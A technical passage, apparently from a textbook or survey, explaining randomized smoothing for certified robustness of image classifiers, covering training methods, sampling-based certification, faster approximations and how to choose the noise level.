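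Two methods from 2020 aim for similar gains without running an attack. MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, adds a term to the loss that rewards a larger certified radius. The exact radius depends on vote counts and so has no useful gradient. MACER substitutes the average softmax probabilities, here written F̄, to obtain a smooth version of the formula in Theorem 1:

$$\tilde{R}(x) = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar F_y(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\left(\max_{c\neq y}\bar F_c(x)\right)\right)$$

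This directly addresses the weak incentive in cross-entropy, because Φ⁻¹ keeps growing as the average probability approaches 1.

Jeong and Shin's consistency training replaces the radius term with one that is easier to optimize. It makes several noisy copies of each image and adds a penalty, weighted by λ, when the class probabilities for the copies differ from their average. Horváth and colleagues used λ = 20 at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and λ = 10 at higher noise levels. Training took 3.3 hours, about twice as long as Gaussian augmentation but far less time than SmoothAdv.

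Horváth and colleagues compared all of these methods with the same network architecture. To summarize each model in one number, they used the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set with wrong answers counted as zero. These are their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.50:

| Training method | Average certified radius | Accuracy at r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
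| Gaussian augmentation | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| MACER | 0.668 | 62.4% | 48.2% | 33.2% | 19.8% |
| Consistency | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |

All three methods reduce accuracy at radius 0 and increase it at large radii, and SmoothAdv loses the most at radius 0. At radius 0.25 its certified accuracy was 47.6%, below the 54.2% of plain augmentation. An engineer who only cares about very small changes could therefore use 16 times as much training and get a worse model. Consistency training lost less than three points at radius 0 and caught up with plain augmentation by radius 0.25.

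The test used 500 images, so each percentage has a standard error of about two points, and the small differences between MACER and consistency training at radii 0 and 0.5 could be due to chance. The advantage over Gaussian augmentation is much more certain. Horváth and colleagues trained 50 smaller networks with each method at σ = 0.25, changing only the random seed. The average certified radius was 0.435 for Gaussian augmentation and 0.520 for consistency training, with a standard deviation between networks of about 0.005 for each method.

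No method was best in every setting. On CIFAR-10, consistency training had the largest average certified radius at σ = 0.25, and SmoothAdv had the largest at σ = 1.0, with 0.844 compared with 0.532 for plain augmentation. Gains were smaller on ImageNet, where the best method improved on plain augmentation by 13% to 17% depending on the noise level, compared with 21% to 59% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results for MACER come from the MACER paper, which also reported a smaller loss of accuracy at radius 0 than the other methods.

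### Averaging several networks

Horváth and colleagues' own proposal was to keep the training method and use several networks as one base model. They trained copies of a network with different random seeds and averaged their raw scores for each noisy image. The leading class's margin over a rival varies from one noise pattern to the next, and it is these variations that cost votes. Averaging k networks leaves the expected margin the same and multiplies its variance by

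$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

where ζ is the correlation between the variations of different networks. If ζ were 0.5, ten networks would cut the variance to 55% of its original value, and no number of networks could bring it below 50%. In the experiments, three to five networks provided most of the benefit.

With Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.50, using an ensemble of ten networks instead of one raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.535 to 0.648. A single network with consistency training reached 0.708, and certifying with it takes a tenth of the time, so changing the loss is the better first step. An ensemble of ten networks with consistency training reached 0.756.

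Averaging networks can raise p_A itself, while classifying more noisy copies with a single network only makes the estimate of p_A more precise. In one worked example, averaging 50 networks increased the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies with one network increased it by 28%.

### Noise inside the network

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, which adds randomness inside the network as well as to the input. HyCAS replaces each convolutional layer with three parallel branches. The first removes fine detail, the second limits how strongly its filters can amplify a change, and the third uses random filters. In both training and use, the network adds freshly drawn noise to each branch and blends the results.

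On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, Dhar and colleagues report accuracies of 80.7% at radius 0 and 36.8% at radius 1.0, compared with 65.2% and 23.2% for ordinary smoothing.

The ImageNet comparison may be unreliable because it appears to list the results for ordinary smoothing at half their true radii, which makes that method look much weaker than it is. At σ = 0.25, it shows a certified accuracy of 48.7% at radius 0.25 and zero at radius 0.5, whereas Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5. The entries for σ = 0.50 follow the same pattern.

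The comparison also leaves out SmoothAdv, MACER and consistency training. At the same noise level and radius on CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues measured 37.2% for SmoothAdv and 36.0% for consistency training, about the same as HyCAS. Any advantage HyCAS has over these methods is therefore mainly at small radii.

Another problem is that Dhar and colleagues do not justify HyCAS's own margin certificate for deep networks. The certificate relies on the whole network having a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. They argue that each block meets this limit and that a stack of blocks does too. But Lipschitz constants multiply when one function follows another, so two such blocks can have a constant of 4, and ten can have one of 1,024.

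### Placing a denoiser in front

All of these methods require training a classifier for noisy images. Sometimes that is impossible, for example when a company can only send images to another firm's model and receive labels back. In 2020 Salman and a different group of co-authors proposed denoised smoothing, which leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network in front of it to remove the noise:

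$$f(x+\varepsilon) = f_{\mathrm{cls}}\left(\mathrm{denoise}(x+\varepsilon)\right)$$

The existing proof of the guarantee still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base model. The denoiser does not have to restore the photograph perfectly, since mistakes in its output only reduce p_A. The same construction can also be used for object detectors.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues compared a 110-layer classifier trained only on clean images with the same architecture trained with Gaussian augmentation.

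| Base model | Average certified radius | Accuracy at r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.450 | 77.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% | 30.6% |
| One denoiser | 0.378 | 76.4% | 56.6% | 36.8% | 19.2% |
| Four denoisers combined | 0.445 | 75.2% | 62.2% | 45.8% | 29.0% |

With one denoiser, the smoothed model is almost as accurate as after noise training, but its votes are less consistent and its certified radii are smaller. Combining four denoisers with the same classifier removes most of the gap. This takes less computation than noise training to train the classifier but more to produce each certificate, because every noisy copy has to pass through all four denoisers.

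### Diffusion denoisers

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2023) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise at levels from barely visible to overwhelming. Developers have already trained large ones, so both the denoiser and the classifier can be existing models.

The one complication is that diffusion models expect noisy images in a particular form. During training, a clean image x becomes √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and the number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Smoothing produces x + σz. Multiplying that by √a gives the expected form if

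$$a = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The system computes a from σ, rescales the noisy image, sets the diffusion model to remove that level of noise, and passes the denoised image to the classifier. Many diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles σ. For example, a σ of 0.25 becomes 0.5, which makes a equal to 0.8.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) credit diffusion denoisers with the best certified accuracy at small radii. These denoisers use a single step, because repeating the many steps usually needed to generate an image for every noisy copy would take a great deal of computation. Even one step adds substantial time. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image from 100,000 noisy copies with a 50-layer network, and a denoiser as slow as that classifier would double the time. Training a classifier on noise requires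 more computation at the start but adds none per copy.

Because one diffusion model handles many noise levels, σ can also differ between images without retraining. Sun and colleagues found that the σ that gave the largest certified radius varied widely across CIFAR-10 test images, even with the same diffusion denoiser and classifier. A fixed σ is therefore too high for some images and too low for others.

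Theorem 1's guarantee may not hold when σ is chosen separately for each image, because the theorem assumes that σ is the same before and after the image is changed, and an attacker who alters the image might also alter the choice of σ. Sun and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region around the image. They ensure this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. One smoothed model selects σ from a short list, and its selection cannot change within a radius R_σ. A second smoothed model classifies the image with that σ and has a radius R_c. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each part receives half of the permitted failure probability α.

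The model that selects σ is trained to predict which noise level on the list gives the largest certified radius for each image. Producing these labels requires certifying every training image at every noise level, which takes a lot of computation, so each estimate uses only 100 noisy copies. An error in these estimates can lead to a poor choice of σ, but it cannot invalidate a certificate, because the two smoothed models are certified from scratch for every test image.

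Sun and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods that vary σ between images. On CIFAR-10, the relative improvements were 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, they were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. A 20% relative improvement would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%. The method takes about 60% more computation per image than standard smoothing.

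## Estimating the radius by sampling

Engineers estimate the top-class probability p_A by running the base model on random noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues published two algorithms for this. CERTIFY returns a class and a certified radius but needs many copies. PREDICT returns only the smoothed model's class and can work with far fewer. Both can abstain, giving no answer for that input.

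### The CERTIFY algorithm

CERTIFY uses two sample sizes, n₀ and n, and a permitted failure probability α. Cohen and colleagues set n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 unless they stated otherwise. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of the input, run the base model on each and count the votes.
2. Take the class with the most votes as the candidate, and discard these votes.
3. Draw n new noisy copies, run the base model on each and count the votes k for the candidate.
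4. From k and n, compute a lower bound on the candidate's true probability that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
5. If this bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

A hundred copies are enough to pick the candidate because a bad pick rarely does any harm. If another class has the highest probability, the candidate's true probability is at most one half, so the bound in step 4 exceeds one half with probability at most α, and otherwise CERTIFY abstains. Bad picks are also rare when the input has a useful radius to certify. If p_A is 0.7, the chance that the most probable class fails to win a majority of 100 votes is below 1 in 10,000.

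Step 5 uses the shorter radius formula, which assumes that one other class gets all the remaining votes. The formula in *Position* (2025), a paper about the gap between certified robustness and security, instead combines a lower confidence bound for the leading class with an upper one for the runner-up. It can certify an input whose leading class has less than half the votes, but both bounds must hold at once within the same α.

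### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Step 4 normally uses a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the candidate's true probability is p, the count k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The bound is the point below which a count as high as k would be too lucky to believe:

$$\underline{p_A} = \inf\{\,p : \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\ge k] > \alpha\,\}$$

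Software can compute the lower bound directly as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) gives this formula for smoothed perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints for recognizing altered copies of a picture, and sets the bound to 0 when k = 0.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the model labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "stop sign". The lower bound on p_A is about 0.989, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. If we knew that p_A was exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.58, so sampling reduces it by only about 0.01 here. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the share is the same, but the bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.49.

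For planning, a normal approximation is often good enough. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses one to study how the radius shrinks as n falls. With p̂ = k/n and α = 0.001, the usual approximation is

$$\underline{p_A} \approx \hat p - 3.09\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The gap between the observed share and the bound therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many copies. The approximation is unsafe for computing the certificate when few copies are classified differently from the majority. For 990 votes out of 1,000, it gives a radius of 0.51, larger than the valid 0.49.

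A stricter α lowers the radius only slightly. In the example with 99,000 votes, reducing α from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the radius from 0.572 to 0.567. A vehicle camera that records 10 frames a second needs 36,000 certificates an hour. At α = 0.001, up to 36 of them may overstate the radius on average, while at one in a million the limit is about one in 28 hours. Most of these errors would be small, because an unlucky sample usually puts the bound only just above the true probability.

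### Why the two sets of copies must be separate

We choose the candidate and count its votes on separate copies, because the guarantee for the bound assumes that we chose the class before we saw the votes. Using the same copies for both would save time but break this assumption. Suppose two classes each have a true probability of almost exactly one half. On a single set of 100,000 copies, either class might by luck get the roughly 50,490 votes needed to clear the threshold, and the rule would certify whichever one did. The chance of a false certificate is then about 2α instead of α.

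The error is only a factor of two here because at most two classes can have probabilities near one half. Repeated runs can increase the error more. If an engineer runs CERTIFY ten times on the same image and keeps the largest radius, the chance that that radius is too large can approach 1%.

For the same reason, an engineer who finds that 100,000 copies were not quite enough cannot simply draw more and test again. The first test has already used up all of α, as Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*.

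### The PREDICT algorithm and abstention

A system that needs only the smoothed model's answer can use PREDICT. PREDICT draws n noisy copies of the input, finds the two classes with the most votes, and uses a two-sided test to check whether a fair coin could plausibly have split those votes so unevenly. If the p-value is at most α, it returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains. It can use the same copies to choose the leading class and test it because the two-sided test accounts for either class leading by chance. PREDICT returns a class other than the smoothed model's true answer with probability at most α.

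When 100 copies are split between only two classes, PREDICT returns the top class at α = 0.001 if the vote is 67–33 but abstains if it is 66–34. PREDICT compares only the top two classes and ignores votes for the others, so it can return a class where CERTIFY abstains. Suppose "stop sign" receives 400 of 1,000 votes, "yield sign" receives 250, and other signs share the rest. PREDICT returns "stop sign", but CERTIFY cannot give a radius because 40% is less than one half.

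Cohen and colleagues found that, at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet test images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause many more abstentions without leaving the certified radius, because near its edge the leading class may have only slightly more than half of the vote. The exact smoothed model still gives the right answer there, but PREDICT uses a finite sample and will usually abstain.

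Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear margin. In the example with a bound of 0.989 and σ = 0.25, the share for "stop sign" stays at 80% or more for every change up to 0.25 × (2.29 − 0.84), or about 0.36. With an 80% share, PREDICT abstains on fewer than one in a thousand attempts, even with as few as 100 copies. A vehicle that runs it this way on each frame can therefore rely on getting an answer for changes up to 0.36, whereas the certified radius of 0.57 only rules out a wrong answer, apart from sampling error.

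### The sampling ceiling

A finite sample limits the radius even when the base model is perfectly consistent. Suppose all n copies receive the same label. If the true probability is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value at which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

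With α = 0.001, the ceiling rises very slowly as n grows.

| Noisy copies n | Bound if all votes agree | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Certifying a radius of 3σ takes at least 5,114 noisy copies, 4σ takes about 218,000, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Anyone who needs a radius well beyond 4σ has to raise the noise level instead of drawing more copies.

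### Certified accuracy and the sudden drop

To compare models, researchers run CERTIFY on a test set and plot certified accuracy against the radius r, counting abstentions as failures even at r = 0.

This is an approximate certified accuracy because some of the certificates may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction but left it out of their main results because it was negligible. In a test of 500 images at α = 0.001, the expected number of images with an overstated radius is at most 0.5.

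Published curves decline gradually, then fall straight to zero at the sampling ceiling. At σ = 0.25 with 100,000 copies, every image on which all the votes agree receives a radius of 0.95, however robust the smoothed model is. The height of the drop is the share of test images for which every vote is correct. One dissenting vote lowers the radius to 0.93, and 100 lower it to 0.75.

The drop can mislead readers who compare papers with different sample sizes. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.60 with 10,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000. The same model could therefore have a certified accuracy of zero at radius 1.75 in one paper and well above zero in another.

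Voráček traced part of the problem to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is more cautious than necessary. A count can take only n + 1 values, so the bound cannot have a failure probability of exactly α for every p. If the true probability is above α^(1/n), the bound can never exceed it, and the failure probability is zero. To fix this, he draws one extra random number w between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. When all the votes agree, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, half of the draws then give a radius of at least 3.84σ and 1% give at least 4.07σ, so the curve falls gradually at its end instead of dropping abruptly.

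Voráček proved that no valid bound can be tighter on average. But the extra radius depends on the random draw of w, and among images whose noisy samples all receive the same label, one in a thousand would receive an infinite radius. Redrawing w until the result looks good invalidates the guarantee.

### What sampling costs

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image and 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, both on one consumer graphics card. PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* from these times that certifying all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, of which Cohen and colleagues certified 500, would take more than 1,500 hours on that card.

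At 110 seconds for 100,000 copies, each copy takes about 1.1 milliseconds. At 10 camera frames per second, there is time for about 90 copies per frame, which limits the certified radius to about 1.45σ, or 0.36 at σ = 0.25. Newer hardware is faster, but perception networks have also grown. Small computers are much slower. A Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, took 691 seconds to process 100,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image with a compact network.

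### Stopping early

Engineers often know in advance which radius r they need, and most images do not need 100,000 noisy copies to check whether they are certified at that radius. For r = 0.25 at σ = 0.25, the true probability of the predicted class under noise has to be at least Φ(1), or about 84%. A small sample can show whether an image meets this threshold when its probability is well above or below 84%.

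Horváth and colleagues developed a staged version of CERTIFY to test whether the radius is at least r. It draws 100 noisy copies of the input, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 if necessary, using new copies at each stage. It stops as soon as a lower bound shows that the radius is at least r, or an upper bound shows that a certificate is very unlikely. Each of the four stages is allowed an error probability of only α/4, which keeps the total within α. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to make up for this stricter limit.

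In the example, the first stage certifies an image if at least 96 of 100 votes agree. On CIFAR-10, with one network trained by Gaussian augmentation, that stage decided 75% of images, and only 3% reached the last stage. The procedure used 20 times fewer copies on average, and certified accuracy stayed at 60%. At r = 0.75, it used only six times fewer copies. That radius is 3σ, which the first two stages cannot certify even with a unanimous vote, so they can only reject images.

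Horváth and colleagues designed the procedure partly to offset the extra computation their ensembles require. Averaging networks helps most where p_A is well below 1. The number of copies limits the radius when p_A is already close to 1. To avoid running all ten networks on every copy, they run the most accurate ones first and stop if the first five agree. This rule is the same for every noisy copy, so it counts as part of the base model and the guarantee still holds. Together, the procedure and the stopping rule reduced the number of copies by a factor of up to 55 and the time by a factor of up to 67, compared with ordinary certification of the same ensemble. At radius 1.50 and σ = 0.50, the factors were only 6 and 12.

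Voráček's confidence sequences remove the fixed stages. A confidence sequence gives a bound after every copy, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these bounds are correct at once, so the engineer can stop at any time. One version updates the bound only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and allots a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) to that update. Over all k ≥ 1 these probabilities sum to α, so the total never exceeds α, however long the sampling continues.

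Early stopping keeps the full guarantee for every input and needs no new assumptions about the model or the data. However, it shows only whether the image passes at radius r, so an engineer who wants a curve over many radii must repeat the work or allow for the extra tests. Borderline images still take a long time, so a lower average time does not ensure that a vehicle can process every frame by a fixed deadline.

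### Predicting the vote with a second network

Park and colleagues avoid sampling on new images altogether. They record the base model's votes on noisy copies of many training images, then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image alone. A surrogate can be overconfident, so they measure its errors on a separate calibration set. For each calibration image, they subtract a Clopper–Pearson bound from the predicted share. They then choose an offset δ large enough to cover all but a small fraction γ of these differences. For a new image with predicted share q, the radius is

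$$\tilde R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q-\delta)$$

If the surrogate predicts 0.99 and δ is 0.03, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.44. The radius is valid with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the failure probability of the Clopper–Pearson bounds. Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, using one run of the surrogate instead of up to 10,000 runs of the base model. After about 100,000 images, the surrogate has saved as much computation as it took to prepare its training data.

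The guarantee depends on new images coming from the same distribution as the calibration images. Images taken in snow may not meet this condition if the calibration images were taken in summer. An attacker's altered image does not meet it, and this is a more serious problem. The certificate shows that the smoothed model's answer is constant around the clean image, but the system runs the surrogate on the altered one. The proof does not guarantee that the two models agree on that image.

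### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula. The method runs the network once on the clean image and computes how its internal features respond to tiny changes in the input. It treats this response as linear to approximate the spread of the network's class scores under noise, and converts that spread into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution takes little time because none requires running the network. The method counts how often the leading class wins, applies a Clopper–Pearson bound and uses the ordinary radius formula.

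The time savings are large. On the Raspberry Pi 4, Lin and colleagues report 1.4 seconds per image instead of 691, or 494 times faster. On an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, the method was 28 to 33 times faster. On a data-centre graphics card it was 14 times faster for CIFAR-10 and 11 times faster for ImageNet. Lin and colleagues also claim that it makes noise training unnecessary, and they report these results for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

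| Certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no noise training | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Sampling, with noise training | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, no noise training | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

These results are a reason to doubt the certificates. Direct sampling with 100,000 noisy copies measures a vote share to within about half a percentage point. In these samples, the network without noise training gave the correct class a clear majority for only 8.4% of images, while the formula implies such a majority for 85.4%. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires p_A to be at least 97.7%. The formula gives a p_A that high for three quarters of the images, but sampling does not for any of them.

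The likely cause is the straight-line approximation, which is accurate only for small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28. Lin and colleagues prove an error bound for the Dirichlet step, but it holds only when the scores have a small spread, and it contains a constant they do not calculate for real networks. Their confidence bound accounts for sampling error in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the real votes. Theorem 1 needs a lower bound on the real votes, so the method's radii are only estimates. Engineers should check them against direct sampling before relying on them.

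### Proxy certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a weaker guarantee than ordinary certification, which limits the chance of error for each input. Their proxy certificate, ProxC, gives what they call a marginal guarantee, which limits the average rate of false approvals over many inputs, usually to 5%. A false approval occurs when the proxy accepts an image whose predicted class an attacker has changed.

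To set up the proxy, the method runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images. It adds noise once to each image that fails, since only these can lead to false approvals, and sets a score threshold high enough that few of them pass. For a new image, the method adds noise once, runs the base model and approves the image if the score for the predicted class is above the threshold.

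The guarantee also covers altered images, because the noise limits how much an attacker can raise the chance of approval. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow for this by calibrating to a stricter target than the permitted rate a:

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(a)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

With a = 5% and σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.4% at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75 it is below 0.1%, and 500 calibration images are too few to demonstrate a rate that low. The basic proxy then has to reject everything, so it has no results at that radius.

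On ImageNet at r = 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies reached a certified accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 48.5% for the proxy. At r = 0.5, the figures were 47.6% and 28.0%. The approval step takes one run of the base model instead of 1,950, but the system still uses 50 noisy copies to choose the class, so the total is 51 runs instead of 2,000, a 39-fold reduction. If the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, it approves 72% of images, slightly more than ordinary smoothing does, but the reduction in runs falls to 2.4-fold.

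The rate can average 5% overall and still be much higher in a rare class, such as wheelchair users in a street scene. The clean images must also come from the same distribution as the calibration set, although recalibration needs only a few hundred recent images and no labels. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method to audit datasets, monitor robustness and decide which inputs to certify fully. A per-input guarantee is safer for a vehicle that brakes based on a single frame.

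### What a certification report should state

Two reports can give different radii for the same network because of choices that have nothing to do with its robustness. For others to check a result, a report should include:

- the noise level σ as a standard deviation, the units of the input, and whether the noise comes before or after standardization;
- n₀, n and α, with confirmation that the copies for choosing the class and for bounding its probability were separate;
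- the confidence bound, any extra random draw in it, and whether the radius uses p_B = 1 − p_A or a separate bound for the runner-up;
- any rule for stopping early or discarding copies, and how the calculation allows for it;
- the number of test images and how the researchers selected them, with abstentions counted as failures;
- whether one model produced the whole curve or the researchers picked the best model at each radius;
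- for a surrogate or proxy, the calibration data and whether the guarantee holds for each input or only on average;
- what the deployed system will run on each input, including its number of copies, abstention rate, hardware and time;
- the vote counts for each image, so that anyone can recompute the radii without running the network again.

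## Choosing the noise level for camera images

Adding noise increases the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) only while the base model can still recognize the picture. Suppose an engineer trains a base model at each of three noise levels and certifies the same photograph with all of them:

| Noise level σ | Top-class probability p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
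| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The radius grows when σ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 because p_A stays above the break-even value of 88%, but it shrinks at σ = 1.0 because p_A falls below 74%. The best σ differs between images, so engineers usually choose it from results on many of them.

### Results at each noise level

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured these certified accuracies on 500 ImageNet images:

| ImageNet, radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
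|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The zeros are at radii too large to certify with 100,000 noisy copies, which allow a maximum of 3.81σ. Below that limit, the models' results are closer than one might expect. To certify an image at radius 0.5, the σ = 0.25 model must classify 97.7% of noisy copies correctly, while the σ = 1.00 model needs only 69.1%. The σ = 1.00 model still certifies fewer images because it misclassifies many of them outright.

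The paper's summary table almost certainly has a misprint in the row that lists σ = 0.50 as the best choice for radius 2.0, with a certified accuracy of 19%. The largest radius that σ = 0.50 can certify is about 1.9, and the paper's appendix reports 0% certified accuracy for it at radius 2.0. The 19% belongs to σ = 1.00, so the accuracy at radius 0 in that row should be 44% instead of 57%.

On CIFAR-10, they certified the full test set of 10,000 images:

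| CIFAR-10, radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

Neighbouring noise levels often give nearly the same certified accuracy. At radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 differ by one point, but accuracy on unaltered images is 11 points higher with σ = 0.25. In such cases the lower σ is usually the better choice.

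Diffusion denoisers have since raised certified accuracy at small radii. Sun and colleagues tested one at fixed noise levels with 10,000 noisy copies per image. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy reached 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 46% and 37% in 2019. Some of this gain comes from larger networks, since the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million. Sun and colleagues did not test σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, which might do better at radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the best fixed level gave 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 28.6% at radius 1.0.

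The advantage disappears under heavy noise. On CIFAR-10, at σ = 1.0 and radius 1.0, the diffusion system certified 19.3% of images, compared with 22% for the 2019 noise-trained network. SmoothAdv, the adversarial form of noise training, reached 38% at that radius in 2019.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, offer an explanation. If z is the noise before scaling by σ and ẑ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

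$$x + \sigma\,(z - \hat z)$$

Any error in the estimate is multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew with the noise level. A classifier trained on clean photographs therefore receives less familiar inputs as the noise increases. One remedy is to search for noise patterns that make the classifier fail after denoising, and to train the classifier on those. The reported certified accuracy is higher than that of earlier methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

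### A procedure for choosing σ

The results suggest starting from the radius:

1. Fix the radius r that matters for the application, along with the number of noisy copies n and the failure probability α.
2. Discard every σ whose sampling ceiling is below r.
3. Train one base model at each remaining σ, using the same method.
4. Certify held-out images with each model, and choose the σ with the highest certified accuracy at r.
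5. Certify a fresh test set with the chosen model, and report its whole curve.

The second step depends on the available computing power. With α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, a radius of 1.0 requires σ to be at least 0.26. With only 100 copies, σ must be at least 0.67. An engineer who computes certificates on the vehicle may therefore need much heavier noise than one who computes them offline, and have to accept lower accuracy.

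A σ just above the limit is rarely a good choice, because the model can then certify only images on which almost every vote agrees. But σ need not be far above the limit. On ImageNet, σ = 0.50 is still the best of the three noise levels at radius 1.5, where certification requires that fewer than about one noisy copy in 700 be misclassified.

The fourth step needs enough images to separate close candidates. The three-point gap between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 at radius 0.5 on ImageNet amounts to about 15 images out of 500. If the two models disagreed on 100 images, that lead could well be due to chance. Because r is fixed, staged sampling can determine whether most images are certified at r using few noisy copies, which makes it practical to compare the models on more images. The fifth step uses fresh images because chance has usually favored the winner slightly on the images used for the comparison.

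No model in the table achieves the best result at every radius. For ImageNet, a curve joining the best results would start at 67%, pass through 49% and 37%, and end at 12% at radius 3.0. The model with 67% accuracy certifies nothing at radius 1.0, and the one that certifies 12% at radius 3.0 classifies only 44% of unaltered images correctly. A single vehicle can't have both the 67% and the 12% unless it changes σ from image to image.

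### Noise levels that vary by input

Choosing σ separately for each input can invalidate the certificate. For example, suppose a base model reads a single number and returns class A between −1 and 1 and class B everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies receive class A, and the formula gives a radius of 0.96. If the rule for choosing noise selects σ = 2 at x = 0.1, only 38% of the noisy copies there fall between −1 and 1, so the smoothed model returns class B even though x = 0.1 is within the certified radius.

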